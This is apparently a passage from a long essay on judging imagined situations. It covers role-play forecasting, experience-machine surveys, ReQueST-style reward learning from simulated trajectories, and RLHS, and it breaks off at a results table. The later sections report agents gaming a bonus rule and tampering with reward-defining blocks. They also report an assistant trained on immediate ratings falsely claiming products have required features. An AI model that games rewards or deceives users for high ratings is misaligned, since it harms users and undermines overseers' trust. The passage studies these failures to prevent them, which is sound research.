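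In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green found that people predicted the outcomes of conflicts much more accurately by acting them out than by just thinking about them. He gave participants descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by artists who had occupied a gallery. Some read a description and predicted the outcome. Others played the people involved until they reached a decision, which Green counted as their prediction. The role-players were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for those who just thought about the conflict and 37% for experts in game theory.

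Acting out the roles with other people seems to be essential. Green and Scott Armstrong later asked students to think carefully about how each side in a conflict would see things, but not to act it out. In *Role Thinking* (2011), they report that 33% of the students' predictions were right, compared with 28% expected from guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

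Yahaba's residents did challenge each other when they negotiated the plan. But Green's players played real people whose aims were described to them, while the residents had to invent the people they represented. Green could also compare each result with the outcome of a real conflict. The residents' negotiation has no real outcome to compare it with, because the people of 2060 will never negotiate with the people of 2016.

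Even a perfect score on Green's test would not show that role-players are good judges of what ought to happen. If they correctly predict what the nurses will settle for, the settlement could still be unfair. The players may have predicted it because they were as stubborn or as afraid of a strike as the real negotiators, which would make them worse at judging whether it was fair.

In town planning, too, people can agree on a prediction but disagree in their evaluations. Two residents may both correctly predict that Yahaba will lose a third of its people by 2060, yet one wants to move everyone close to the station, where services are cheaper, and the other wants to keep the outlying villages inhabited. They can use the forecast to estimate what each plan would cost, but not to decide whether keeping the villages is worth the cost.

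An evaluation can also be sound when the forecast behind it is wrong. The Suita officials may be right that, if households purify their own water, the city should spend less on guaranteeing the supply. That judgment would hold even if no household ever did so, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a city where people still drink from the tap. Anyone who collects ratings should therefore record the role-players' assumptions about the future as well as their preferences, so that others can tell which ratings to set aside when an assumption turns out to be false.

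## Whether people would enter an experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined the experience machine, a device for asking whether anything matters in life besides how it feels. People living in Yahaba in 2060 will be able to say whether the role-players chose well, but nobody has ever been in an experience machine. Researchers have therefore had to rely on the weakest of the usual checks, which is to reword the question and see whether the answers change.

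### Nozick's offer

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks the reader to suppose that scientists could give her any experience she wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. She would pick two years of experiences from a large library, believe while inside that they were really happening, and then come out briefly to pick the next two years. Other people could plug in too, so she would not have to stay out to look after them. In a 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of her life.

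Nozick expected people to refuse to enter the machine, and inferred that they care about something besides their experiences. He suggested that they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. He thought there is no fact about whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind.

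Nozick's argument counts against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Many philosophers treated the machine as a decisive objection, and Dan Weijers (2013) lists more than two dozen of them in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* But something can lack value even if most people value it. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which most people care about reality because it is worth caring about. This version is weaker if something else explains equally well why people refuse to enter the machine.

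Building the machine would not settle the matter. Users who were enjoying themselves and thought it was all real would say that life was wonderful. Nozick argues that such a report leaves something out. He describes a person whose friends secretly sneer at her work and whose children secretly detest her. She would call her life happy, but few parents would want it for their child.

### Told they are already inside

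In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published an experiment that asked people whether they would leave an experience machine rather than enter one, a reversal Adam Kolber had suggested in 1994. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, apologises, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

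De Brigard asked three groups of 24 students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave it for their real lives. Among students told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave. The figure was 13% among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

The prison result is weak evidence against Nozick. Someone can value reality and still prefer a simulated life to a real one in prison, and Nozick had set aside comparisons with terrible alternatives. The Monaco result is more surprising. Half of the participants chose to stay, although anyone who cared only about reality and pleasure should have left, since the life in Monaco was real and sounds more pleasant than most students' lives.

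These groups were very small, so a result of 12 out of 24 is compatible with about 30% to 70% in a larger population. De Brigard also did not ask similar students Nozick's original question, as Weijers points out, so we can't tell exactly how much the reversal changed their answers. In another version, which said that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% chose to stay.

### Why people might stay on either side

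De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only 6% preferred what the other group had. The two groups may have had different needs, but students also tended to keep what they had when researchers gave them either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, with about 90% declining to swap.

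A common explanation is that people give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain, according to Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013). Let R be how good a person thinks her life outside the machine would be, and M how good she thinks her life inside would be. If she is outside and counts what she would lose double, she enters only if

M > 2R.

If she is already inside, she leaves only if

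R > 2M.

So unless one life seems more than twice as good as the other, she stays in the one she has. She could refuse both Nozick's offer and De Brigard's without caring whether either life is real. But swapping lives is very different from swapping mugs, and the model does not explain why about half of De Brigard's students chose to leave for a life they knew nothing about.

Much of what looks like attachment to reality, or to the present state of things, may be attachment to particular people. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's scenarios treated relationships differently from Nozick's, since leaving the machine could mean losing everyone you know. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tested the importance of relationships on American online workers. Of 140 people asked to consider a machine that would simulate enhanced versions of their favourite people, 42%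 thought it best for themselves to accept. Among another 101 people, who read the same offer but learned that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% did. Weijers told both groups to ignore the effects on anyone else.

### Choosing for Boris

Weijers's earlier experiments tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. First-year students each read one of seven scenarios. Only 16% of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario wanted to plug in.

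In the scenario Weijers thought least biased, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Students had to say which life would be best for Boris from now on, assuming the machines always worked perfectly and ignoring the effects on his family and friends. Of 77 students, 55% chose the machine.

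Intermediate versions show where the increase of about 40 points came from. Removing distractions such as worries about malfunction added about 16 points while students were still choosing for themselves. Having them choose for a stranger added another 12. Splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality, so that neither option was simply his present state, added 12 more.

Weijers concludes that the answers to this version are not strong evidence for or against hedonism. That seems right, though choosing for a stranger may not only remove bias but also make pleasure easier to recommend, because a student who has never met Boris does not have to picture what he would lose.

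Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris's life in the machine is also far more enjoyable, so people who value reality but value pleasure more would still choose the machine for him. In a new version where the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 online workers chose reality. There was no option to say that the lives were equally good, which Buscicchi considers a serious mistake, but only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

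A more important limitation is that Boris would lose nothing by living in reality in this version, so anyone who suspects that reality might matter a little should choose it. Together, the two experiments suggest that most people put some value on reality, but about half would give it up for enough pleasure, at least when choosing for a stranger.

### A machine or a pill

People may refuse to enter the experience machine only because they dislike tanks and electrodes. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's scenario with one in which a pill provides the pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill.

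But someone who takes the pill still sees the real world and meets her real friends, and just enjoys them more. The 24-point rise could come from the less frightening technology or from keeping contact with reality, which is what Nozick said people wanted. Researchers could separate these explanations by offering a pill that produced the machine's full illusion.

### Reasons the scenario had ruled out

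Weijers also asked students to explain their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario. Such reasons include worries that the machine might break down or fail to deliver the promised pleasure. Some students wrote that they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick says that others can plug in too.

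Weijers counted another 10% as having imagined things not in the scenario, including people who found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi reasonably objects that Nozick gave the artificiality of the machine's world as a reason to refuse.

Philosophers make these mistakes too. Among people who preferred reality, Guido Löhr (2018) found one or the other in the answers of 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople. For example, one philosopher would stay out because their girlfriend would be sad.

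These mistakes cannot account for the whole majority against the machine. Suppose Weijers had thrown out 44% of the 66 refusals, about 29 people, and kept all 13 acceptances. The share refusing would still have been

37 / (37 + 13) = 74%.

But the reason a student writes down may not be the real one. She may have disliked the idea at once and then looked for a reason to write down. If so, removing the bad reasons would leave the bad judgments in place.

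Some raters will probably replace a scenario's assumptions with their own. For example, a rater told to assume that an AI agent never leaks private information may still rate the agent lower because she expects a leak.

Smith went further and argued that no survey about the machine can work, because respondents can't think as they would if the choice were real. The shock experiments with mice support this as a claim about how people behave. Buscicchi replies that a calm respondent may judge better than a frightened one, and that the aim is to get a good judgment rather than to predict what people would do.

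### If neither more nor less would be better

Bostrom and Ord proposed a general check for status quo bias, the reversal test, and applied it to the debate about raising human intelligence. Suppose someone thinks that a medically safe way of making everyone more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. We then ask her whether making everyone less intelligent would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level happens to be better than any level near it. This would be quite a coincidence, so she needs to explain why it is true. If she can't, it is reasonable to suspect that she prefers the present level because it is the present one.

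Sometimes there is a good explanation. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. The disadvantages of changing can also outweigh the benefits, which may be why the United States should keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. A change might also carry a small chance of disaster.

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test, the double reversal test, to take such costs and risks into account. In their scenario, a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent the rise. People who wouldn't add it accept the higher level along with its costs and risks, so it is hard to see why they should refuse to reach that level by treatment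 alone.

The reversal test is meant for things that can go up or down by degrees, whereas entering the experience machine is all or nothing. De Brigard's experiment changes a person's starting point, which is a related but different check. The reversal test would suit a question about how much time people should spend in virtual worlds. Someone who thinks that either an hour more or an hour less each day would be bad should be able to say why today's amount is best.

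Developers could use the test on raters too. If a rater says that an AI agent should ask for permission no more and no less often than it does now, the current frequency may be best, or she may just be used to it. The test can't show which is true, but developers might be able to learn this from her explanation.

### An error or a value

Refusing to enter an experience machine and refusing to leave one contradict each other only if the two choices are alike in everything that matters. Someone defending these refusals can say that they are not. In both cases a person keeps her own life, with the people she loves and the work she has begun, and wanting that need not be a sign of confusion. Bostrom and Ord similarly allow that the students who kept their mugs may have grown fond of them, and that it is not irrational to act on such a feeling. But they add that someone making an ethical judgment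 has to work out what would be good, not just report what she likes.

Weijers sets a stricter standard. A child's first pair of shoes may be worth keeping because they bring back happy memories, but it would be irrational to prefer them to something that gave more joy, other things being equal. This standard cannot settle the argument about the machine because it measures the shoes by the joy they give, and Nozick was asking whether joy is all that counts.

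The defence of people who refuse weakens Nozick's argument, though. If they value their own lives whether real or simulated, their refusal may be sensible, but it is weak evidence that they value reality.

If people had refused the machine in every version, researchers could have ruled out the tank, the starting point and worries about family as explanations. They still could not have concluded that refusing was right, because everyone might have made the same mistake, such as failing to imagine how real the machine would seem. People's answers may also change as the technology becomes familiar. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people more interested in virtual reality were more willing to enter, as were people who had felt more depressed that week. Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so these links could be due to chance.

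De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to people who already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. They may have come closest to living in an experience machine, but they know their world is virtual, meet real people there, and can log off.

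## Training an agent on imagined trajectories

Engineers can test people's judgments of an imagined drive by training a car on them and seeing whether it stays on the road on a test track. They can't test judgments of an experience machine this way, because nobody can build one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration with a method called ReQueST, in which a computer invents situations, a user judges them, and an agent learns from the judgments.

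An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that driving off a cliff is bad by driving off one. The method is meant to solve this problem. The kind of human feedback Christiano and colleagues described doesn't remove the danger, because people see clips of things the agent has already done. If the agent has never been near a cliff, nobody has had a chance to tell it to keep away.

### From recordings to a planner

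ReQueST starts with recordings of an agent moving around, usually at random, with no rater involved. A neural network learns from these recordings to predict what follows each action. The trained network is a simulator, which many researchers call a world model. It can also estimate the probability of any trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions.

The program then composes new trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The networks are trained on the same labels but start from different random settings, so their predictions tend to be similar for scenes like those the user has judged and to differ for others.

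Each label carries a fixed reward. In one experiment, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the ensemble gives a step a 90% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe, the predicted reward is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

After each round of labels, the networks train again and the program composes new scenes, until the user is satisfied with the ensemble's predictions. The agent acts in the real environment only after that. It runs possible plans through the simulator, picks the one with the highest total predicted reward, takes the first step and plans again.

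### Choosing what to ask

Ideally, the program would show the rater the scene whose label would most improve the final agent. Nobody can calculate which scene that is for a realistic task, because it would mean averaging over every possible trajectory and working out how the agent would behave after each possible label. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes for this calculation.

One method is to compose the scene on which the ensemble disagrees most, because labeling that scene is likely to change the ensemble's predictions. In a car racing game, these scenes showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down.

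Another approach is to compose the scene with the highest predicted reward, so that the user can correct the prediction if it is wrong. In a simple navigation task, the first examples showed an agent moving up and to the right to reach a goal. The ensemble then predicted even higher rewards further up and to the right, so the early scenes composed this way lay in the far corner of the map, well past the goal. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before the agent had acted on it.

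The program also searches for trajectories with the lowest predicted reward. In the racing game, these showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could, which rarely happens in ordinary driving. Of the four kinds of query, these low-reward ones contributed most to the car's performance.

Finally, the program generates scenes as different as possible from those already labelled. These help early on, when the ensemble has been trained on too little data for its disagreements to be very informative. But they can become repetitive. In a test with handwritten digits, the program kept producing grainy versions of the same few digits.

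### What one answer can reveal

Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to illustrate the value of unusual scenes. Suppose a user's reward function either counts deaths or forbids turning the trolley towards anybody. In most scenes, the side track is either empty or has more people on it than the trolley's current track, so the same action is best under both functions.

If the two functions are equally likely, the uncertainty about which is right is one bit, as with a fair coin:

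−(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1.

Even a thousand labels for the common scenes would leave the odds at 50-50, because they provide no information about which function is right. The functions give opposite answers when there are five people ahead and one on the side track, so a reliable label for that scene settles the question and provides the full bit of information.

People are less reliable than this. If the user gives the answer that fits her reward function only 80% of the time, one label provides

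1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

The kidney raters changed their answers most often on close calls, so the questions that best distinguish moral views may also be the ones people answer least consistently.

The calculation also assumes that one of the two functions is correct. Some participants in the shock experiments wanted to spread the harm fairly, a preference neither function represents. A program limited to these two functions would assign one of them to such a person and treat the question as settled.

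### Realistic scenes and informative ones

A program that looks only for informative scenes will produce some that make no sense. ReQueST therefore chooses the trajectory τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J(τ) measures how useful the scene is by one of the four standards, p(τ) is its probability according to the simulator, and λ sets how much that probability counts. Suppose a bizarre scene has a usefulness of 2 and a probability of one in a million, while a familiar one has a usefulness of 1 and a probability of one in a hundred. With λ at 0.1, the bizarre scene scores higher, 0.62 to 0.54. Raising λ to 0.2 puts the familiar scene ahead, 0.08 to −0.76.

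If λ is too low, the user may see scenes she can't interpret, but if it is too high, she sees only scenes like those in the recordings and misses rare ones, such as five people ahead of the trolley and one on the side track. The navigation task needed λ at zero because the agent would later face a part of the map that it rarely reached in training, whereas the racing game worked best when every scene followed the simulator exactly. The researchers also had to start each scene from a real recorded image, because the results were otherwise incomprehensible even at high values of λ.

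People who write vignettes also have to choose how familiar to make the situation. The future in the AI glasses forum may have been too familiar, and Nozick's experience machine may have been too strange.

However, p(τ) measures how much a scene resembles the recordings, not how well a person can understand it. A cow on the racetrack would be very improbable, but raters would easily understand the scene. A developer who wants people to judge new situations should therefore test separately whether raters understand them, instead of relying on λ to ensure it.

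### Users made of code

The users in the 2019 experiments were simulated by programs that labelled scenes according to the researchers' own definition of good and unsafe behaviour, so the experiments included none of the hesitation or misreading of pictures that can occur with human raters.

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started training in the corner furthest from the trap, but it started the final test next to the trap. Two comparison methods learned only from moves the agent had actually made. They failed to learn that the trap was unsafe, and their agents got caught in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's ensemble correctly classified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

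Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce a difference like this. They also wrote its simulator by hand, and the program could generate queries about any point on the map. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse.

The racing game is better evidence, because there the program learned its simulator from recordings. ReQueST beat both comparison methods even though the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. The comparison methods' cars rarely left the road in training, so their reward models had few examples of what to avoid. The results support the way ReQueST chooses questions, but they don't show whether people can answer them.

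### Apples at the edge of a cliff

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with people. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each steering a character around a 3D arena that contained two apples in the open and a third behind a gate. One version of the arena had no walls, so the character could fall off the edge. The researchers asked the contractors to explore as widely as possible without falling, and trained a simulator on the recordings.

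Judging the simulated clips took only another 10 hours. One contractor spent eight hours on 500 random clips. The program then generated 200 clips with very high or very low predicted reward, and one contractor spent two hours judging them. For each clip, the contractor drew a reward sketch, a curve whose height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment. The instructions set the height at 0 when no apple was in view, 10 when the agent was right beside an apple, and −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, even if an apple was nearby.

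The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes the contractors made while recording.

The researchers then removed every recording with a fall, trained a new simulator, collected new sketches and trained a new reward model. The new agent was about as safe as before. This result matters most for judging unfamiliar situations, because the agent learned to avoid falling even though neither it nor its simulator had any record of a fall. But the contractors already knew what an edge was and had instructions to mark it as bad. They could also give the −10 before a fall, so the simulator only had to show the ground near the edge.

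Part of the agent's reward came from a rule the researchers wrote, rather than from the contractors. The contractors' sketches gave high values for being close to an apple, so the best plan would have been to walk up to one and stand there. To prevent this, the rule added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 (on a scale from −1 to 1) and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This happens when the agent eats an apple and it disappears, but also when the agent approaches an apple and turns sharply away. The agent sometimes did the latter repeatedly to collect the bonus.

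ReQueST's high-reward clips are meant to expose such tricks in advance. But the program generated them using only the reward learned from the sketches, not the bonus, so it did not search for ways to exploit the rule. A developer who combines human judgments with such rules should search for ways to exploit the total reward, including the bonus.

### Dangers that people recognise on sight

Rahtz and colleagues say their method assumes people can recognise an unsafe state, or at least the states around it. People can see, for example, that a character is near a cliff. The assumption is less reliable when the danger is sudden. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor looks safe until it lets go. For such cases, they suggest that recordings of dropped plastic cups might be enough to teach a simulator what happens when a cup is dropped.

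In another version of the arena, the danger was harder to understand. The agent's reward signal depended on the distance between two red blocks. The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart and collect a high reward without eating apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. But the contractors' instructions told them to draw −10 whenever the agent came close to a block, so they didn't have to work out that the blocks were part of the reward system or why moving them was wrong. The experiment shows that people can pass on a known rule by judging imagined scenes, but it is weaker evidence that they would discover the rule themselves.

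Rahtz and colleagues expect this to become a problem, since future AI systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognise. Reddy and colleagues give more ordinary examples, such as running a public transport system or planning a series of drug treatments, where a user may not be able to tell from a trajectory how well the agent is doing. Similarly, the bicycle-selling agent's messages may look polite and sensible even though one of them reveals the seller's lowest price. The damage appears later, if at all, so some researchers show raters simulated consequences of advice before asking them to judge it.

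### Driving inside the simulator

ReQueST is slow to compose trajectories. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) found that it took more than three minutes to compose a single 50-step trajectory for the racing game. ReQueST's safest model used 75 of these, and the user would have had to wait about four hours for them.

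In their own method, called DROPJ, the user drives the car inside the learned simulator, sometimes staying on the road and sometimes deliberately leaving it. All the clips came from ten drives of about 30 seconds each. By the researchers' measure, they were more varied than ReQueST's (25.6 against 14.4). The car trained with DROPJ also scored higher with the same kind of labels, though the difference was only weakly significant. However, the clips only include dangers that the user thinks to create. A person can think of driving onto the grass, but may not think of the behaviour a faulty reward model would favour. The researchers suggest adding a few rounds of ReQueST to cover such cases.

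DROPJ also records part of the reason for each preference. The user first says whether each of two clips is safe. If only one is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are, the user picks the better one, which gets a label of 0.75. Under the usual formula for turning scores into choice probabilities, a label of 0.75 trains the reward model to score the better clip about 1.1 points higher, whereas a label of 1 keeps pushing the scores apart. The trained car slowed down for bends and almost never touched the grass, but it covered less road than a car trained on preferences alone. This method partly addresses the complaint by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a preference doesn't show why someone holds it, though it works because the researchers knew in advance which reason would matter.

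A second person labelled the same 600 pairs of clips. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that showed something unsafe and on 23% of the others. This suggests that people agree more about visible danger than about good driving. But the 2% understates disagreement, because either person could skip unclear pairs, and at least one of them skipped 210 of the 600. Many of the skipped pairs contained simulator glitches or were open to dispute.

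Agreement about danger matters because wrong answers about unsafe clips harm the car's driving more than wrong answers about safe ones. When the researchers deliberately changed 60% of the answers about safe driving, the car drove only slightly worse. When they changed answers about unsafe clips, its driving held up with error rates of up to about 10% but failed above 15%.

The reward model also learned something narrower than "stay on the road". The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but much worse when they changed both. They think the model had learned to seek grey and avoid green. A rater who marks a clip as unsafe because the car might lose its grip has no way to give the model that reason.

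### When the simulator is wrong

A rater can judge only what the simulator shows. In the arena, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The contractors had instructions to draw 0, the same value as for looking at a wall, when they couldn't tell what was happening. Christiano and colleagues had instead excluded comparisons that a rater could not make. Drawing 0 seems riskier, since it could teach an agent that an unreadable future is acceptable and better than a visible danger.

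Clear pictures can also mislead raters. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which a faulty simulator lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A rater asked which run is better might choose the shorter one and so reward the agent for exploiting the fault. If asked which run is more realistic, the rater would reject the one that passes through a wall.

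They use answers to the second question to repair the simulator, concentrating on the parts where an ensemble's predictions differ. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correct predictions in ten-by-ten mazes rose from 88% to 97%. However, these comparisons were made by a program that could consult the true maze. People would probably do well with walls and falling objects. They have much weaker intuitions about how a market full of AI agents would react to an offer, so they might not notice errors in a simulator of such a market.

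Even a perfect reward model wouldn't remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the true environment ranks them the other way round. It proves that if the range of possible behaviour is large enough, exploitability is essentially unavoidable for any simulator whose ranking differs at all from the true one, apart from trivial cases. The proof shows that the simulator ranks at least one pair of behaviours in the wrong order, not that an agent will find it. But agents search for high predicted reward, which makes such errors more likely to matter. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping these errors small.

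Errors also build up during training. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that an agent reaches only after its behaviour has changed. Some newer systems therefore keep updating the simulator. In *Rollback* (2026), a robot practises in a simulator that returns to critical moments and tries different actions, while real attempts continually correct the simulator's physics. Within eight hours, the robot beat the average human player at ball tossing and tabletop curling. These corrections come from real attempts, so they aren't available for a situation that doesn't exist yet.

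### Judging robots in generated video

Simulators have become much better since 2022, when contractors watched blurry pictures 96 pixels wide. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind used its video model Veo to generate realistic eight-second clips of a two-armed robot, seen from four cameras. People watched the clips and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials.

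The judgments ranked eight versions of the robot's control system accurately, but they underestimated how often each version succeeded. So a developer could use them to choose between versions, but not to decide whether one was reliable enough to sell.

The researchers also edited hazards into the scenes, such as a sharp object near a computer, and looked for unsafe behaviour. They reproduced some of this behaviour with a real robot. Their approach resembles ReQueST's search for low-reward scenes. *StressDream* (2026) similarly steers a video simulator towards likely failures, then uses them to decide which examples should count most in further training.

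People who judge a generated clip have to assess both the robot's performance and the video's realism. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term outcome preservation for a clip that ends in the same success or failure as a real attempt would. It describes one system in which people give each clip a single rating for both task success and realism, and another model learns to imitate the ratings. Separate ratings would be more useful, because a low combined score could mean a clumsy robot or a bad video. People who see only the video also can't check whether its movements match the robot's commands, and *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) found clips in which they did not.

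Training on generated experience can work well. *Ctrl-World* (2025) reports that it raised a robot's success rate on new instructions from 38.7% to 83.4%, though the simulator could still fail on precise movements and long tasks. But in much recent robotics work, people no longer supply the reward. Some simulators predict success, and other systems use automatic judges trained on earlier human ratings. Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 ways of checking robots and found that cheaper and more frequent judgments are generally weaker evidence of whether the robot has done what people wanted. The risk of replacing people also grows as situations become less like those the automatic judge learned from.

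### When people disagree about what is good

In all these experiments, the researchers had already decided what counted as success. Nobody disputed that the car should stay on the road. Reddy and colleagues explained their method with the trolley problem, which is different because people who fully understand the scene still disagree about it.

Suppose half the raters label turning the trolley good and the other half label it unsafe. With enough labels, every network in the ensemble will predict a 50% chance of each. The networks then agree with one another, so a search for disagreement will stop producing trolley scenes, as though the raters had settled the question. With the rewards from the navigation task, the predicted value of turning the trolley is

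0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5.

The agent would therefore refuse to turn it. The raters were evenly divided, so the researchers' choice of −10 as the penalty for unsafe steps determined this result.

Such choices also affected the racing cars. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other traffic, Kazantzidis and colleagues gave each kind of danger its own weight. When they lowered the weight for grass from 1 to 0.95 and kept potholes at 1, the car avoided nearly all the potholes but drove on the grass more often. When they swapped the weights, it almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Users had said which clips were unsafe and why, but the designers decided how the car should trade one danger against another by setting these weights.

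Smaller disagreements between labellers can also affect an agent's behaviour. In the simpler game, the second labeller mostly treated clips at the edge of the road as safe, while the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second labeller's answers went near the edge slightly more often. To find out whether a disagreement matters, a developer could train one agent for each group of raters and compare how the agents behave in the disputed scenes.

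## Rating AI advice after seeing simulated outcomes

A contractor can see the harm in a clip of a simulated robot walking off an edge, but a conversation with an AI adviser usually ends before the advice has had any consequences. If a shopper rates a chatbot just after it has helped her choose a television, her rating depends on how good she expects the television to be, and most of what she knows about it came from the chatbot. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing the rater a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a rating.

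### Foresight and hindsight

Raters give foresight feedback before they see what follows from the advice, and hindsight feedback afterwards. In both cases the developer wants to know how well things go for the person who took the advice. Take one possible course of events τ, which starts when the conversation ends at step k and lasts N more steps. Liang and colleagues define its utility as

U(τ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

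The reward r measures how good one step is for the person, given the world's state s, her action a and her preferences θ. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The expected utility EU(s, z) is the average of U over everything that could follow if the conversation leaves the world in state s and the person in state of mind z.

The shopper doesn't know s, because she can't see which features the television has. The foresight value averages over her own beliefs, b:

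foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z).

The hindsight value averages over the beliefs of a simulator, P:

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w),

where w is the information the simulator has. The conversation shapes her state of mind z, and so it also shapes her beliefs b. It has no effect on P if the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The assistant can still influence what she buys, but it can't influence what the simulator predicts will follow.

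Foresight training can teach an assistant to mislead people even if nobody programs it to. Training reinforces replies that get high ratings, and a reply that makes a customer expect a good television gets a high rating whether or not it is true. Liang and colleagues call the result "positive illusion", in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good points and leaves out bad ones.

### A false claim that earns five stars

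The paper scores a shopper's utility as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys an item without the feature she requires. An item with the feature scores 1 if she doesn't mind the price. If she wants to pay as little as possible, the score is the price of the cheapest item with the feature divided by the price she paid. For example, if she paid $500 when the cheapest item with the feature was $400, the score is 400/500 = 0.8.

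In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the three on offer are all 4K. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claims that two of them are 8K, and the customer buys the cheaper one for $1,021. If she believes the claim, she has good reason to give five stars, but her utility is −1. The assistant trained with hindsight tells her that none is suitable, so she buys nothing and her utility is 0.

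Suppose the false claim leaves her 95% sure that the television is 8K. The foresight value of the conversation is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9,

compared with 0 for the honest answer. Once a simulated outcome shows her a 4K picture, the false claim is worth −1 and the honest answer wins.

Keeping the conversation from the simulator stops the assistant from distorting the predicted outcome, but the assistant can still gain by steering people towards actions that the simulator overrates. Liang and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that the method works even with an inaccurate simulator because the assistant can't gain by manipulating errors that don't depend on what it writes. Suppose the simulator can't tell the televisions apart. If it gives each a 30% chance of being 8K, buying one is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 whatever the assistant claimed, so the assistant gains nothing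 from a false claim. If it gives each a 70% chance, buying is worth 0.4, which is better than leaving the shop, so the assistant would gain by talking customers into buying, with false claims if those worked.

### Language models as customers

In the training experiments, a language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop whose service it preferred. The assistants were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of these models, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and wrote 1,200 further scenarios for testing.

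The researchers trained the assistants in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the assistant write new replies and adjusts it so that a reward model scores them highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to a range of −1 to 1.

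| Training | What the simulated customer saw before choosing | Satisfaction | Utility |
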